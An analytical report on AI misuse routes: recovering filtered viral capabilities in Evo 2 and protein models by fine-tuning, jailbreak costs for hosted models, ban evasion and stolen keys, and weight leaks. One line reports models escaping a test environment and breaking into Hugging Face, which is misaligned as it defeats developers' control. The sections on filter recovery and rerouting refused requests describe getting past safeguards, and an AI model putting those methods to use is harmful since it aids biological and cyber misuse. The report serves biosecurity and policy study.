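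The user gets back a score, a shape or a new sequence. A score can help a doctor judge whether a mutation is likely to cause disease. In the best-known demonstration of designing new sequences, researchers fine-tuned Evo 2 on thousands of genomes from bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect only bacteria, and had it design new genomes. Of the 285 designs they tested, 16 worked, according to Arc Institute's *Evo 2*.

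Homeland Security Newswire's *AI‑Designed Viruses Are a Test of Whether Biosecurity Can Keep Pace* explains that a sequence on a computer is still several steps from a physical threat. Someone has to make the genetic material, assemble it correctly and test it under the right laboratory conditions. Evo 2 doesn't help with any of these steps, but a chatbot may.

| Task | Chatbot | Biological AI model |
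|---|---|---|
| Explain or troubleshoot a laboratory procedure | Yes, with frequent errors | No |
| Find and summarise published research | Yes | No |
| Choose a biological tool and write code to run it | Often | No |
| Estimate the effect of a mutation | Mainly by running a biological tool | Yes, with very uneven accuracy |
| Propose a new protein or genome | Mainly by running a biological tool | Yes, though many designs fail |

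Biosecurity researchers used to divide the risks by type of model. Language models would "raise the floor" by helping novices, and biological AI models would "raise the ceiling" by helping experts design something more dangerous. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black describe this division in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, an article on the blog of GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance.

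Under the minimum-cost rule, the two kinds of model are therefore rarely alternatives, since an expert who only wants to rank mutations has no use for a stripped chatbot and a novice who wants laboratory advice has no use for Evo 2. Someone who needs both a new design and help building it needs both models, so their costs add up. Easy access to biological AI models makes an unrestricted chatbot more useful to that person.

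### Chatbots that run biological tools

People are also starting to use the two kinds of model together. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026), a RAND team gave seven language models web access and asked them which biological tool suited a given function. Many scored around 80%. They did worse when the question described a realistic design problem and they had to work out the required function themselves.

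The team then had the models operate two tools, one that predicts which mutations help a virus evade immunity and one that designs proteins. The models could do this, but most did not succeed every time, and they often failed because they mishandled data. Adding biological detail to the instructions didn't reliably help. The exercises were deliberately simple, so they don't show whether a model could guide a novice through a real design project.

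Closed models often declined these tasks, especially those involving viral proteins. That gives someone who wants help with them a reason to remove the refusals from an open model. Biological AI models could therefore increase demand for tampering with chatbots.

### How few biological AI models have safeguards

Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* (2026) covers 1,196 models released since September 2024. It reports that 2.3% were tested for dangerous capabilities, 2.5% had documented risk assessments and 3.2% had safeguards of any kind. Righetti and colleagues cite it when they write that developers ran biosecurity tests on fewer than 2.5% of releases.

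Even these low figures overstate how common tests and safeguards are among specialised models, because the database includes general-purpose language models from the largest AI companies. Those language models account for 68% of the models with tests and more than half of those with safeguards. Only 1.4% of the other models, about 17, have a safeguard, and roughly a third of those rely on filtered training data. An earlier count, Epoch AI's *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage*, also found safeguards on fewer than 3% of models, so they don't seem to have become much more common.

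The figures may be slightly too low, since Epoch AI used language models to read most of the papers and could count only what developers had documented. Developers published the weights of only about 23% of the models. A missing safeguard often doesn't matter, because much of the field's work, such as drug design, may have little to do with pathogens.

The Global Risk Index is a better guide to the dangerous part of the field. To compile it, RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, found 1,131 AI-enabled biological tools and assessed 57 of the most advanced. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* reports that they rated 13 of the 57 "Red", meaning high concern, and 15 "Amber", meaning the tool should be reviewed case by case. Several of the Red tools can do things like predict which mutations would help a pandemic pathogen evade immunity.

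*Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) reports that more than 60% of the 13 Red tools, or at least eight, are open source. A tool's availability seems to count towards its rating, which would partly explain the high share. A Red rating is a reason for closer testing and doesn't show that anyone could make a weapon with the tool. But someone who wants one of the open-source Red tools probably has no safeguard to remove.

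RAND's Steph Guerra says in Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) that much of what drug companies produce is proprietary, which already restricts access. She is more concerned about open tools and data, including those from universities.

### Evo 2 and the viruses its developers left out

Evo 2 is one of the few open biological AI models with a safeguard that outsiders have tested thoroughly. Its developers excluded from the training data all viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including people, animals and plants). In their own tests, the sequences Evo 2 generated for proteins of dangerous viruses were "effectively random". But anyone can download the weights and fine-tune the model on the missing viruses.

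Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025, *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*) fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 on the genomes of 110 harmful viruses that infect people, and kept 12 more aside for testing. For comparison, they fine-tuned another copy on bacteriophages.

Their main measure was perplexity, which shows how uncertain a model is about the next letter of a sequence. Perfect prediction would score 1, and random guessing among DNA's four letters would score 4. The table shows median scores from this study and from a later replication by Righetti and colleagues.

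| Study | Viral genomes | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black and colleagues | Used in fine-tuning | 3.84 | 2.16 |
| Black and colleagues | Kept aside | 3.83 | 3.55 |
| Righetti and colleagues | Used in fine-tuning | 3.61 | 2.44 |
| Righetti and colleagues | Kept aside | 3.60 | 3.09 |

Before fine-tuning, Evo 2 was barely better than a blind guess on these viruses, so the filter had worked. Afterwards it was much better on the viruses it had trained on and only slightly better on the others. The copy that Black and colleagues fine-tuned on bacteriophages scored 3.73 on the genomes they had set aside, and the difference between that and 3.55 could be due to chance.

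The team also tested whether the model could pick out mutations that help the virus behind COVID-19 escape antibodies, although it had never trained on that virus. The score is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen escape mutation above a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5. The original Evo 2 did no better than guessing, and the fine-tuned version scored 0.59, which is a partial recovery but still a weak prediction. To save computing power, the team had shortened the stretch of DNA that the model could read at once, which may have limited its performance.

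### Recovery in under an hour

*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) reports the fastest recovery. After 50 training steps, the same version of Evo 2 predicted a viral species it had not trained on about as well as it predicted harmless DNA from its original training data. This took 0.72 hours on one H100, which costs about $3 at $4 an hour.

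That result holds only for close relatives. The fine-tuning data contained other species from the same genus, and closely related viruses have very similar genomes. When the researchers left out a whole genus and trained on the rest of its family, perplexity fell by about 20% after 1,000 steps in one case and did not fall significantly in the other, even after 2,000 steps.

A longer run, which took 28.9 H100-hours and cost about $116, improved the model's predictions of how mutations affect viruses. Their correlation with laboratory measurements rose from 0.034 to 0.164, where 1 would be perfect agreement. This was close to the result for ESM-2, a protein model whose developers had not filtered out viruses. *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, a summary of the work by Wei, Siegel and Henderson, calls a correlation of around 0.2 far too low for reliable malicious use.

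Wei and colleagues found that some of the ability had survived the filter. They trained a very simple predictor on Evo 2's internal activations, without changing the model, and it did about as well as the same kind of predictor built on ESM-2. Evo 2 seems to learn general features of genomes that also apply to viruses, and filtering out only viruses can't prevent that.

### A weekend with a coding agent

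Righetti and colleagues tested whether this work still takes a specialist. One of them, Kamile Lukosiute, who had no experience in biology, used Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, to try to repeat the study by Black and colleagues. She finished in a weekend in March and spent about $760 on computing and the agent. The agent put together a dataset from public sources and ran the fine-tuning without ever refusing.

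The improvement on the viruses in the training data was far too large to be chance. On the viruses held out of training, the improvement had a p-value of 0.10, meaning that a difference at least this large would appear about one time in ten even if fine-tuning had no effect on unfamiliar viruses. The test set was small, and the run ended while the model was still improving, so a longer run might have given a clearer result. The experiment shows that the agent could teach Evo 2 about particular viruses, but it doesn't show that the model could apply what it learned to others.

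The experiment is also weaker evidence about novices than the phrase "non-biologist" suggests. Lukosiute had worked as an AI engineer, and she had training code that Black and colleagues had lacked, because another team had published it in the meantime. There was also no comparison with someone working without an agent. But the authors seem to be right that biology expertise is no longer much of an obstacle to fine-tuning these models. Fine-tuning is ordinary research practice in this field, and about one in five models in Epoch AI's database was adapted from someone else's.

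Claude Code cooperated, whereas RAND's tests met with frequent refusals. This may be because fine-tuning a genome model looks like ordinary programming, while RAND's questions openly involved viral proteins. If so, someone who wanted to modify a biological AI model might not need to tamper with a chatbot. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, raises the similar possibility that agents will help users re-create functions that developers have restricted or filtered out.

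### Was the filter an obstacle in the first place?

Righetti and colleagues say they published their result partly because it adds little to what people can already do. Other public models outperform the fine-tuned Evo 2 on some tasks relevant to misuse. Black and colleagues had measured one such gap on the antibody test, where their fine-tuned model scored 0.59 and an existing tool designed for that task scored 0.8.

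For that purpose, an attacker who spent several hundred dollars would get a worse tool than one they could already use. The three recovery studies show that Evo 2's safeguard is weak, but even a strong one would have made no difference for this task.

The filter could still matter for work that other open models can't do. Black and colleagues note that a single fine-tuned genome model might handle a much wider range of tasks than a specialised tool. They tested only prediction and say that future work should also test the design of new sequences. The filter is probably most valuable against the design of working viruses of the excluded kind, because Evo 2 has already designed working bacteriophages and substitutes for that ability may be harder to find. None of the three studies measured whether a fine-tuned Evo 2 could design such a virus.

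### What a controlled experiment found

Nobody can say exactly how much of Evo 2's lost ability fine-tuning restored, because there is no unfiltered Evo 2 to compare it with. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), including researchers at AISI, avoided this problem by training some models on the full collection of proteins and others on collections without viral proteins. The models used the design of ESM-2 at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters.

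The filters mainly affected predictions about viral proteins. In the largest model, removing all viral proteins from the training data lowered the average correlation between its predictions and laboratory measurements of viral mutations by 0.124, and left results for other proteins almost unchanged. Filtering also had more effect on larger models, because unfiltered models improved more with size than filtered ones did.

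Fine-tuning on the missing proteins then restored average performance to the level of the unfiltered models. This cost about \$1 for the 150-million-parameter model, \$14 for the 650-million one and \$47 to \$79 for the 3-billion one. The models became slightly worse at predicting other proteins, but the loss was small compared with what they regained.

These costs rise faster than model size, and Maiwald and colleagues suggest that recovery could become a real obstacle for much larger models. Recovery still seems affordable at 40 billion parameters, the size of the largest Evo 2, where a rough extrapolation puts the cost at about \$2,000. But the extrapolation is based on a handful of models, each trained only once, and Evo 2 has a different design.

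These attacks on protein models restored the lost ability. For the largest model, this took between 0.25% and 0.42% as many tokens as pretraining. The longest attack on filtered text models in *Deep Ignorance* used about 0.06% and failed. The protein models may therefore have recovered partly because the attacks on them were longer relative to pretraining, and a longer attack might also succeed on text models.

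The filtered models existed only for the experiment. The published ESM-2's training data included viral proteins, so an attacker who wanted this capability could download it for free. Training the 3-billion-parameter model from scratch without a filter would cost only about $19,000 at the prices Maiwald and colleagues assume.

### Cheap computing and expensive data

Other biological AI models are also fairly cheap to train. Righetti and colleagues estimate that training AlphaFold 2 cost about \$1 million at 2021 prices and could now cost as little as \$50,000. They estimate that the Protein Data Bank, the public archive that supplied its data, cost about \$12 billion over several decades. By these estimates, the data cost 12,000 times as much as the training did in 2021, and 240,000 times as much as it might today. Their estimates are rough, but even with large errors the data would still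 have cost far more than the training.

Scientists and their funders have already paid the \$12 billion, and anyone can download the archive for free, so the sum is not a barrier to attackers. Three graduate students at MIT took four months to build Boltz-1, an open model about as accurate as AlphaFold 3. For any capability that a model can learn from public data, an attacker mainly needs computing power and skill, and programming agents are making the skill easier to obtain.

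Scarce data protects against a capability when nobody has published the relevant measurements, because an attacker would have to do the experiments. That takes a laboratory, trained people and probably years. Epoch AI thinks progress in biological AI depends more on the amount and quality of data than on computing power. This is one reason rules that apply only above a training-compute threshold may miss the riskiest biological tools, as GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* argued in 2024.

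Righetti and colleagues think data may be a strong bottleneck but are unsure how far this holds. A small dataset might be enough for one narrow, harmful task. Agents could also collect results now scattered across the appendices of published articles, and new research programmes may release data that doesn't exist yet. Righetti and colleagues therefore support proposals to restrict access to the most dangerous new datasets, so that researchers would have to prove who they are and what they want the data for.

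The fine-tuning results partly support such controls. When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some viral families from the training data, the 650-million-parameter model lost ability mainly on those families and learned little about them from the rest. Wei and colleagues likewise found that fine-tuning transferred poorly between more distant relatives. An attacker would therefore usually need data on the target virus or its close relatives.

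The protection would be incomplete, though. When Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned a filtered model only on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, its correlation on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63% of the original gap with the unfiltered model. Restrictions also can't withdraw sequences that are already public, and those sequences were enough for all the recoveries described here.

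Restricting access to unreleased data has an advantage over filtering a single model's training data. An attacker who can't get the data will find it harder to fine-tune Evo 2, adapt an unfiltered model or train a new one.

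## Is it easier to jailbreak a hosted closed model than to tamper with an open one?

Which is easier depends mostly on which hosted model the attacker picks and how long the work will last. Finding a jailbreak for the worst-defended leading models costs between \$24 and \$300 and requires no hardware. Jailbreaking the best-defended ones takes an expert several hours, and the company can fix the weakness afterwards. Someone who expects to use a model for months would usually do better with an open one whose safeguards have been removed, unless they need a capability that open models don't have yet.

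### One payment or many

An attacker who strips the safeguards from an open model has to do it only once and can then use the model in private for as long as they like. With a hosted model, they can lose access after a successful jailbreak, because the company looks for jailbreaks to fix and accounts to close.

Suppose a jailbreak costs $J$ to find and works for $L_J$ months before the company fixes it, and an account costs $A$ and lasts $L_A$ months before the company bans it. Over a project of $m$ months, long enough to outlast both, getting past the safeguards costs roughly

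$$m\left(\frac{J}{L_J} + \frac{A}{L_A}\right)$$

If a \$278 jailbreak lasted one month and accounts were free, six months of access would cost \$1,668. The one-month lifetime is hypothetical, but the cost of jailbreaking grows with the length of the project, unlike the cost of tampering with an open model.

The formula leaves out the cost of running the model, and including it would favour the hosted route. Renting eight H200s to run a trillion-parameter open model costs \$32 an hour at the rate assumed earlier, even when they are idle. A hosted provider charges only for use, so a few questions cost very little. Companies that sell access to stripped open models offer the same convenience with no need for a jailbreak, but the customer has to trust the seller's promise not to keep records.

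Once somebody publishes a good stripped model, everyone else can use it indefinitely, whereas a published jailbreak may stop working once the company learns of it. People who find a good jailbreak therefore have a reason to keep it to themselves. Not every company fixes known jailbreaks, though, and some leading models can still be jailbroken with techniques that have been public for a long time.

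### How much work a jailbreak takes

AISI tests hosted models by looking for universal jailbreaks, which work on a wide range of harmful requests. A universal jailbreak is a better measure of danger than a single rude or alarming reply because a harmful project needs many answers. AISI has found one for every system it has tested, and the jailbroken models' answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

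Jailbreaking some systems now takes much more effort than it did. AISI compared two leading models released six months apart, using requests about biological misuse. An expert broke through the older one's safeguards in 10 minutes with a jailbreak that was already public. The newer one took more than seven hours, and the testers had to invent a new jailbreak. They expect a novice would need far longer.

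Biology is one of the best-defended subjects, however. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), Xander Davies, who works on these tests at AISI, described a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but only about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Companies have built extra monitoring for a few subjects and left the rest to ordinary refusal training. AISI also found that some models answered certain malicious requests without a jailbreak.

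In July 2026, the research group FAR.AI tried 1,500 attacks, all assembled from publicly documented techniques, on each of four leading models. It counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. Finding one cost about \$58 for Grok 4.5 and \$278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts the cost at only \$24 in Grok's weakest subject. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

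| Hosted model | Subject | Effort to find a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Older of two leading models (AISI) | Biological misuse | 10 minutes |
| Model released six months later (AISI) | Biological misuse | More than 7 hours |
| One model (Davies) | Biological misuse | About 5 hours |
| The same model (Davies) | Other harmful requests | About 10 minutes |
| Grok 4.5 (FAR.AI) | Weapons and hacking | About \$58 |
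| Gemini 3.1 Pro (FAR.AI) | Weapons and hacking | About \$278 |
| Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol (FAR.AI) | Weapons and hacking | None found; above \$14,200 |

An attacker running FAR.AI's search would have spent \$14,200 before giving up, so that figure is a lower limit for that kind of search. It isn't a lower limit for a skilled person who invents a new attack, which is how AISI's testers jailbroke the newer of the two models they tested. At \$200 an hour, seven hours of such a person's work would cost \$1,400. A jailbreak can work on some requests without being universal, and Anthropic had a month to make fixes before FAR.AI published, so Schneier on Security's June headline, *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026), doesn't necessarily contradict FAR.AI's result.

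Automation may make jailbreaking easier again. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated method that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Davies expects attacks and defences to keep improving together, and thinks companies are a long way from stopping a determined attacker.

More capable models are not much harder to jailbreak. When AISI compared models' scores on science questions with how well they resisted attacks in a public competition, capability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance. Resistance seems to depend on how much work the company puts into its defences, which would explain why leading models differ so much.

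AISI's comparison with open models comes closest to a direct answer. AISI's experts could defeat an open model's safeguards very quickly, but they were about as quick with closed models from less careful companies, or with well-defended models on less protected subjects. For an expert, tampering is therefore much easier than jailbreaking the best-defended models on the best-defended subjects, but otherwise the two are fairly similar in difficulty.

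### Bans, logs and stolen accounts

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. The total covers every kind of violation, including use from countries where the company offers no service, so it is a poor measure of how many people wanted help with something dangerous. Anthropic reversed 42,000 of the 398,000 bans that users appealed, or about 11%, up from about 3% (1,700 of 52,000) in the previous half-year. Either Anthropic is banning more people by mistake or it has become more willing to reverse a ban.

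A determined user can get around a ban fairly easily. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, reports that the operator of one banned platform regained access within days, and that an Iranian malware developer worked from free accounts spread across 16 single-user organisations. For people like these, $A$ is close to zero.

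Using stolen credentials is cheaper still in some ways, because the victim pays for the computing. The activity also appears at first to be the victim's own. Companies that build software on Claude use API keys, long passwords that let a program use the model and charge the company's account. Criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters used one stolen key for about three weeks, and a French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys.

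This means hosted use isn't always traceable. But an attacker needs the skill to steal a key or the contacts to buy one, and buyers can get cheated. One group that Anthropic investigated sold cheap access to Claude, secretly passed its customers' requests to a different model, and stole their passwords.

Monitoring probably has more effect on long projects than on single questions, because an operation that runs for weeks leaves thousands of messages that investigators can connect even when each looks harmless. Anthropic says it has passed information from its cases to governments and other companies. Someone who runs an open model privately avoids this monitoring and reporting.

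iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Gray Swan, a company that tests AI safety, found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure. A persistent user may therefore get more help, but may also be more likely to be caught.

### Fine-tuning a model on the company's servers

Some developers of closed models let customers fine-tune them. The customer uploads training examples, and the company trains a separate copy of the model on them and hosts it on its own servers. This lets the customer tamper with the copy without ever holding its weights. AISI warns that access to fine-tuning may create weaknesses that are difficult to fix. The warning makes sense because a small number of examples can undo refusal training in an open model, and a closed model's refusal training may be just as easy to undo.

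However, the company has several chances to stop this. It can inspect the examples before training, test the finished copy, run its usual filters on the customer's prompts and the copy's outputs, and delete the copy. An attacker who has an open model's weights faces none of these checks.

The company also controls how long the training lasts, so a defence such as Booster could be useful for a hosted model. Booster resisted a short attack with few harmful examples, but not stronger attacks.

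Fine-tuning a closed model makes sense for an attacker only if that model is clearly better than the open ones. The attacker also has to give the company training examples that could reveal what they want, which is a serious drawback for anyone worried about detection.

### What people caught misusing hosted models did

Anthropic's September 2026 disclosure includes five biology cases, which it believes are the first any company has made public. The people in them are working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that they meant harm. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that the company withheld their names partly because it was unsure of their aims. The cases are therefore better evidence of how people respond to a refusal than of how someone would try to make a weapon.

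The clearest example is a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. In May 2026 a safety filter blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would make the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. The platform's developer had built a way to reroute requests to a competitor's model when Claude would refuse them. After Anthropic banned the accounts, the developer extended the rerouting to other, more permissive models and wrote a test that failed if a blocked request reached Claude.

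This is displacement, in which an attacker switches to another route when one becomes harder. Switching took very little effort here, and the developer didn't need to jailbreak Claude because another model would answer. Anthropic doesn't say whether the other models were open or closed.

In another case, a researcher spent several weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The researcher used only Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of Anthropic's weakest models, because filters on the stronger ones block this kind of work. Anthropic thinks the help was mostly clerical. Open models usually trail closed ones by four to eight months, so by then they were probably at least as capable as these two, and someone who knew all the options and what each required might have chosen an open model. The researcher may not have known about open models, may have lacked the hardware to run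 them, or may have used them too, which Anthropic couldn't have seen.

The other three cases needed no jailbreak:

- A customer of a reselling service had Claude Opus 5 draft a whole grant application on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The filter allowed it because the research focused on weakening the virus.
- Two researchers worked on venoms and toxins that could lead to medicines or to poisons. Anthropic had designed its filter to stop novices from making known biological weapons, so most of this work went through.

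The hours AISI spends on a jailbreak may therefore be irrelevant for a trained scientist with a plausible purpose. The main obstacle in these cases was getting an account. Anthropic concludes that companies should offer their strongest biological capabilities only to verified users. That would help with this problem, though Anthropic sells such access and so has a commercial interest in the idea.

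Only one case of misuse that Anthropic disclosed involved Claude Fable or the restricted Mythos models, and it was a case of copying a model's abilities. This may mean their safeguards work, but Fable was available for only about three months of the period, few people have access to Mythos, and Anthropic can report only what it detected.

### The misuse that nobody sees

Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable or new, so they can't be used to infer typical misuse. The larger problem is that nobody can monitor a stripped model on a private machine the way a company can monitor its own servers, so even if most attackers used open models, nearly all the detailed disclosures would still come from companies that host closed ones.

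Private use of a local model occasionally becomes visible when the same person also uses a hosted one. A researcher in China who was building software to plan attacks on air defences used Claude alongside a model on an internal network. In Mali, a consultant used Claude to build a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic banned the account but could do nothing about the finished system, because it runs on local models.

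These two people combined the routes, using the stronger hosted model for difficult engineering and a model of their own for work that had to stay private or keep running. Two cases are too few to show how common this is, but the split makes sense, and stronger safeguards on either kind of model would affect only part of the work.

### Which route is cheaper for whom

A jailbreak is worthwhile only if it gets the attacker something that easier routes don't. The Frontier Model Forum uses this principle in a draft scale for rating jailbreaks in hacking, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*. A jailbreak scores zero for capability gain if existing models or tools can already do the same thing. As those alternatives improve, a jailbreak that scores well today could score zero in a year or two.

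For a single question, a hosted model is usually easier. A novice who doesn't care about detection can try several in a few minutes, and one may answer without a jailbreak. If none does, downloading a small model with its safeguards already removed is probably easier for a novice than inventing a jailbreak. An expert could do either easily, so the quality of the answer matters more than the effort.

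For months of work, a stripped open model is cheaper than jailbreaking a hosted one, if it is capable enough. This is clearest in biology, where the best hosted safeguards are strongest and open models score nearly as well as hosted ones on written questions. Novices can avoid most of the difficulty by using a copy that someone else has stripped. Anyone seriously worried about detection also has reason to prefer an open model, even if it costs more, unless they can use somebody else's account.

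An expert who wants to break into a well-defended network has the most reason to jailbreak a hosted model, because open models are still months behind. The OpenAI models that solved AISI's hardest network test had their usual safeguards switched off, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). An attacker would have to get past those safeguards and avoid losing the account during the run, which took GPT-6.2 Astra at least five hours. A criminal group that expects to extort millions could justify spending a few thousand dollars on a jailbreak, but a ban halfway through might expose the operation.

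## How likely is an attacker to get leaked or stolen weights?

Most attackers have little chance of getting the weights of a leading closed model. There seems to have been no publicly confirmed leak of a major developer's private weights since January 2024. A government with a large hacking operation could probably steal such a model, but it would have good reason to keep the copy to itself. An ordinary attacker therefore needs someone else to steal the weights and publish them.

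### What a thief gets

A stolen copy comes without the filters and monitoring on the developer's servers, and its refusal training is usually easy to remove. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the standard study of the subject, lists only two things a thief needs besides the weights to misuse the model. These are the computing power to run it and knowledge of its architecture (how its parts fit together), which the thief might be able to work out from the weights.

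Some leaked or stolen copies may have few refusals to remove. ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’* reports that in July 2026, OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model with "reduced cyber refusals for evaluation purposes" when the models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Developers may also keep a copy of the base model, which has not been trained to refuse. A thief who can choose between versions has more reason to take one of these than the version the public uses.

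### The weights that have leaked

In 2022, weights leaked from NovelAI, a company that sells an AI image generator. A Hugging Face forum thread, *anything-v3.0 DMCA*, contains the text of a copyright complaint dated 12 November 2022 about people distributing the company's leaked checkpoint files (saved copies of a model's weights). Another user in the thread disputed that the company had sent the uploader any such notice, so the thread is weak evidence for the details.

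The LLaMA leak is much better documented. Meta released the model in February 2023 to researchers it approved case by case, and within weeks someone posted a download link on the forum 4chan, as CyberScoop reported. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* called it the first public leak of a major technology company's proprietary AI model. By 4 March, according to gHacks' *Brace for impact*, one user had the smallest version running in about 22 GB of graphics memory, which a good gaming card has.

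After LLaMA leaked, Meta's terms still restricted the people who respected them. Stanford researchers fine-tuned LLaMA to follow instructions but withheld their weights while they discussed the matter with Meta. *Runaway LLaMA*, a DeepLearning.AI article, notes the irony that bad actors would use the leaked model anyway.

In January 2024, a model called Miqu appeared on 4chan. According to VentureBeat, Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked it. It was a compressed copy of an older model that Mistral had built on Meta's Llama 2. According to The Decoder, it did at least as well as Mistral's best open model in early tests by users, and on one benchmark only GPT-4 beat it. Mistral had put a watermark in the copy, which could help trace a leak but doesn't stop anyone from using the model.

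LLaMA and Miqu leaked after their developers gave copies to outsiders. A company that only hosts its model avoids that risk, though its own staff and contractors can still leak the weights.

### Leaks of other things

The best-known security incidents of 2025 and 2026 exposed other things:

- In November 2025, the music-generation company Suno found that a hacker had reached outdated source code. The hacker reportedly also got contact details for hundreds of thousands of customers, according to Engadget's *A hacker accessed Suno source code*.
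- In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code through a packaging error, as OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026) records. CPO Magazine puts it at about 512,000 lines.
- In April 2026, a group of outsiders used Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview model through a contractor's systems. Anthropic told Bloomberg it was investigating the report, according to Gizmodo.
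- The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face exposed internal datasets and users' credentials, and ITPro's account mentions no stolen weights.

None of these gave anyone a copy of a closed model. Claude Code only sends requests to a model, so its source code doesn't let anyone run the model privately. A company can cancel stolen credentials, unlike a copy of the weights. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) observe in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that a stolen training recipe is valuable only to people who have the computing power, data and engineers to use it, or who can sell it to people who do.

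The Mythos incident is the most worrying of the four. Anthropic had limited the model to about 40 companies, but David Lindner, a security executive at Contrast Security, told Fortune (2026) that thousands of people at those companies probably had access and that a leak was therefore nearly inevitable. Anthropic could still close the accounts, but a similar lapse might have been irreversible if the companies had held the weights.

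The lack of reported thefts is good evidence that no leading closed model is circulating publicly, because somebody would have noticed, but it is much weaker evidence that nobody has stolen one. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted said the vast majority of the most advanced state operations they knew of had never become public.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed about 30 experts, listed 38 ways to get at weights, and divided attackers into five classes by the resources behind a single operation. It then defined a security level for each class, SL1 to SL5. A company at a given level can probably stop that class of attacker and every weaker one, but for SL5 RAND says only that a system could "plausibly" stop most operations by the top class. The table gives the upper limit on resources for each class, as reprinted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues.

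| Level | Attacker it is meant to stop | People and time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | 1 person, several days | \$1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | 1 person, several weeks | \$10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and company insiders | 10 people, several months | \$1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers | 100 people, a year | \$10 million |
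| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years | \$1 billion |

The insiders in the third row have far less money than the criminal groups, but they already have access. RAND grouped the two because defending against them costs about the same.

SL1 and SL2 are mostly ordinary good practice. From SL3 up, a company has to restrict how its own staff use the weights and build several independent layers of protection (two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5). At SL5, it keeps the weights on a network with no connection to the outside world, except for the copies that serve customers. RAND wrote in 2024 that reaching SL5 was "currently not possible".

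The levels summarise expert opinion, and the experts disagreed most about the top ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), developed with leading AI companies and government partners, sets out some of the SL5 requirements but leaves many other necessary controls for later versions.

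### Where the laboratories stand

Eleven AI companies' safety policies cover the security of weights, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, but few companies say which RAND level they have reached. Google DeepMind says it has implemented SL2. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* finds that believable and guesses that OpenAI is slightly above SL2. Anthropic's 2025 policy required its more capable models to be "highly protected against non-state attackers", which sounds like SL3. But AI Lab Watch points out that Anthropic narrowed the standard to exclude attacks by some insiders just before having to meet it. This is a serious gap because many outside attackers can take over an insider's access.

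A later commentary, Attack Surface AI's *Closing the AI Security Gap*, puts the leading companies at roughly SL3. The strongest attacker SL3 is meant to stop has a hundred times the budget of the strongest attacker SL2 is meant to stop. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by FAR.AI, says researchers' laptops sometimes still hold weights. RAND's SL2 benchmark requires a company to keep weights only on servers, so any company where this happens falls short of SL2 on that point.

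None of these assessments puts a company at SL4, so a determined state could probably steal weights from any of these companies. According to AI Lab Watch, Google DeepMind's policy recommends roughly SL4 only for future models that could do AI research with almost no human involvement. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic now recommends SL4 for the whole industry, and he criticises the company for separating that recommendation from what it promises to do on its own.

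Security that was adequate in 2024 may also offer less protection now. Nevo warns in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that AI models will increasingly help attackers who have fewer resources. GPT-6.2 Astra's cheap runs against AISI's hardened but unwatched test network suggest that RAND's budgets may overstate what some attacks now cost.

### What theft costs, and who pays

RAND's budgets describe the size of an operation and are not prices for a model. A state that already has the staff and tools pays much less for one more operation than it would cost to build everything from nothing. On the other hand, some operations fail. If an attempt costs $B$ and succeeds with probability $p$, the average cost of a success is

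$$\frac{B}{p}$$

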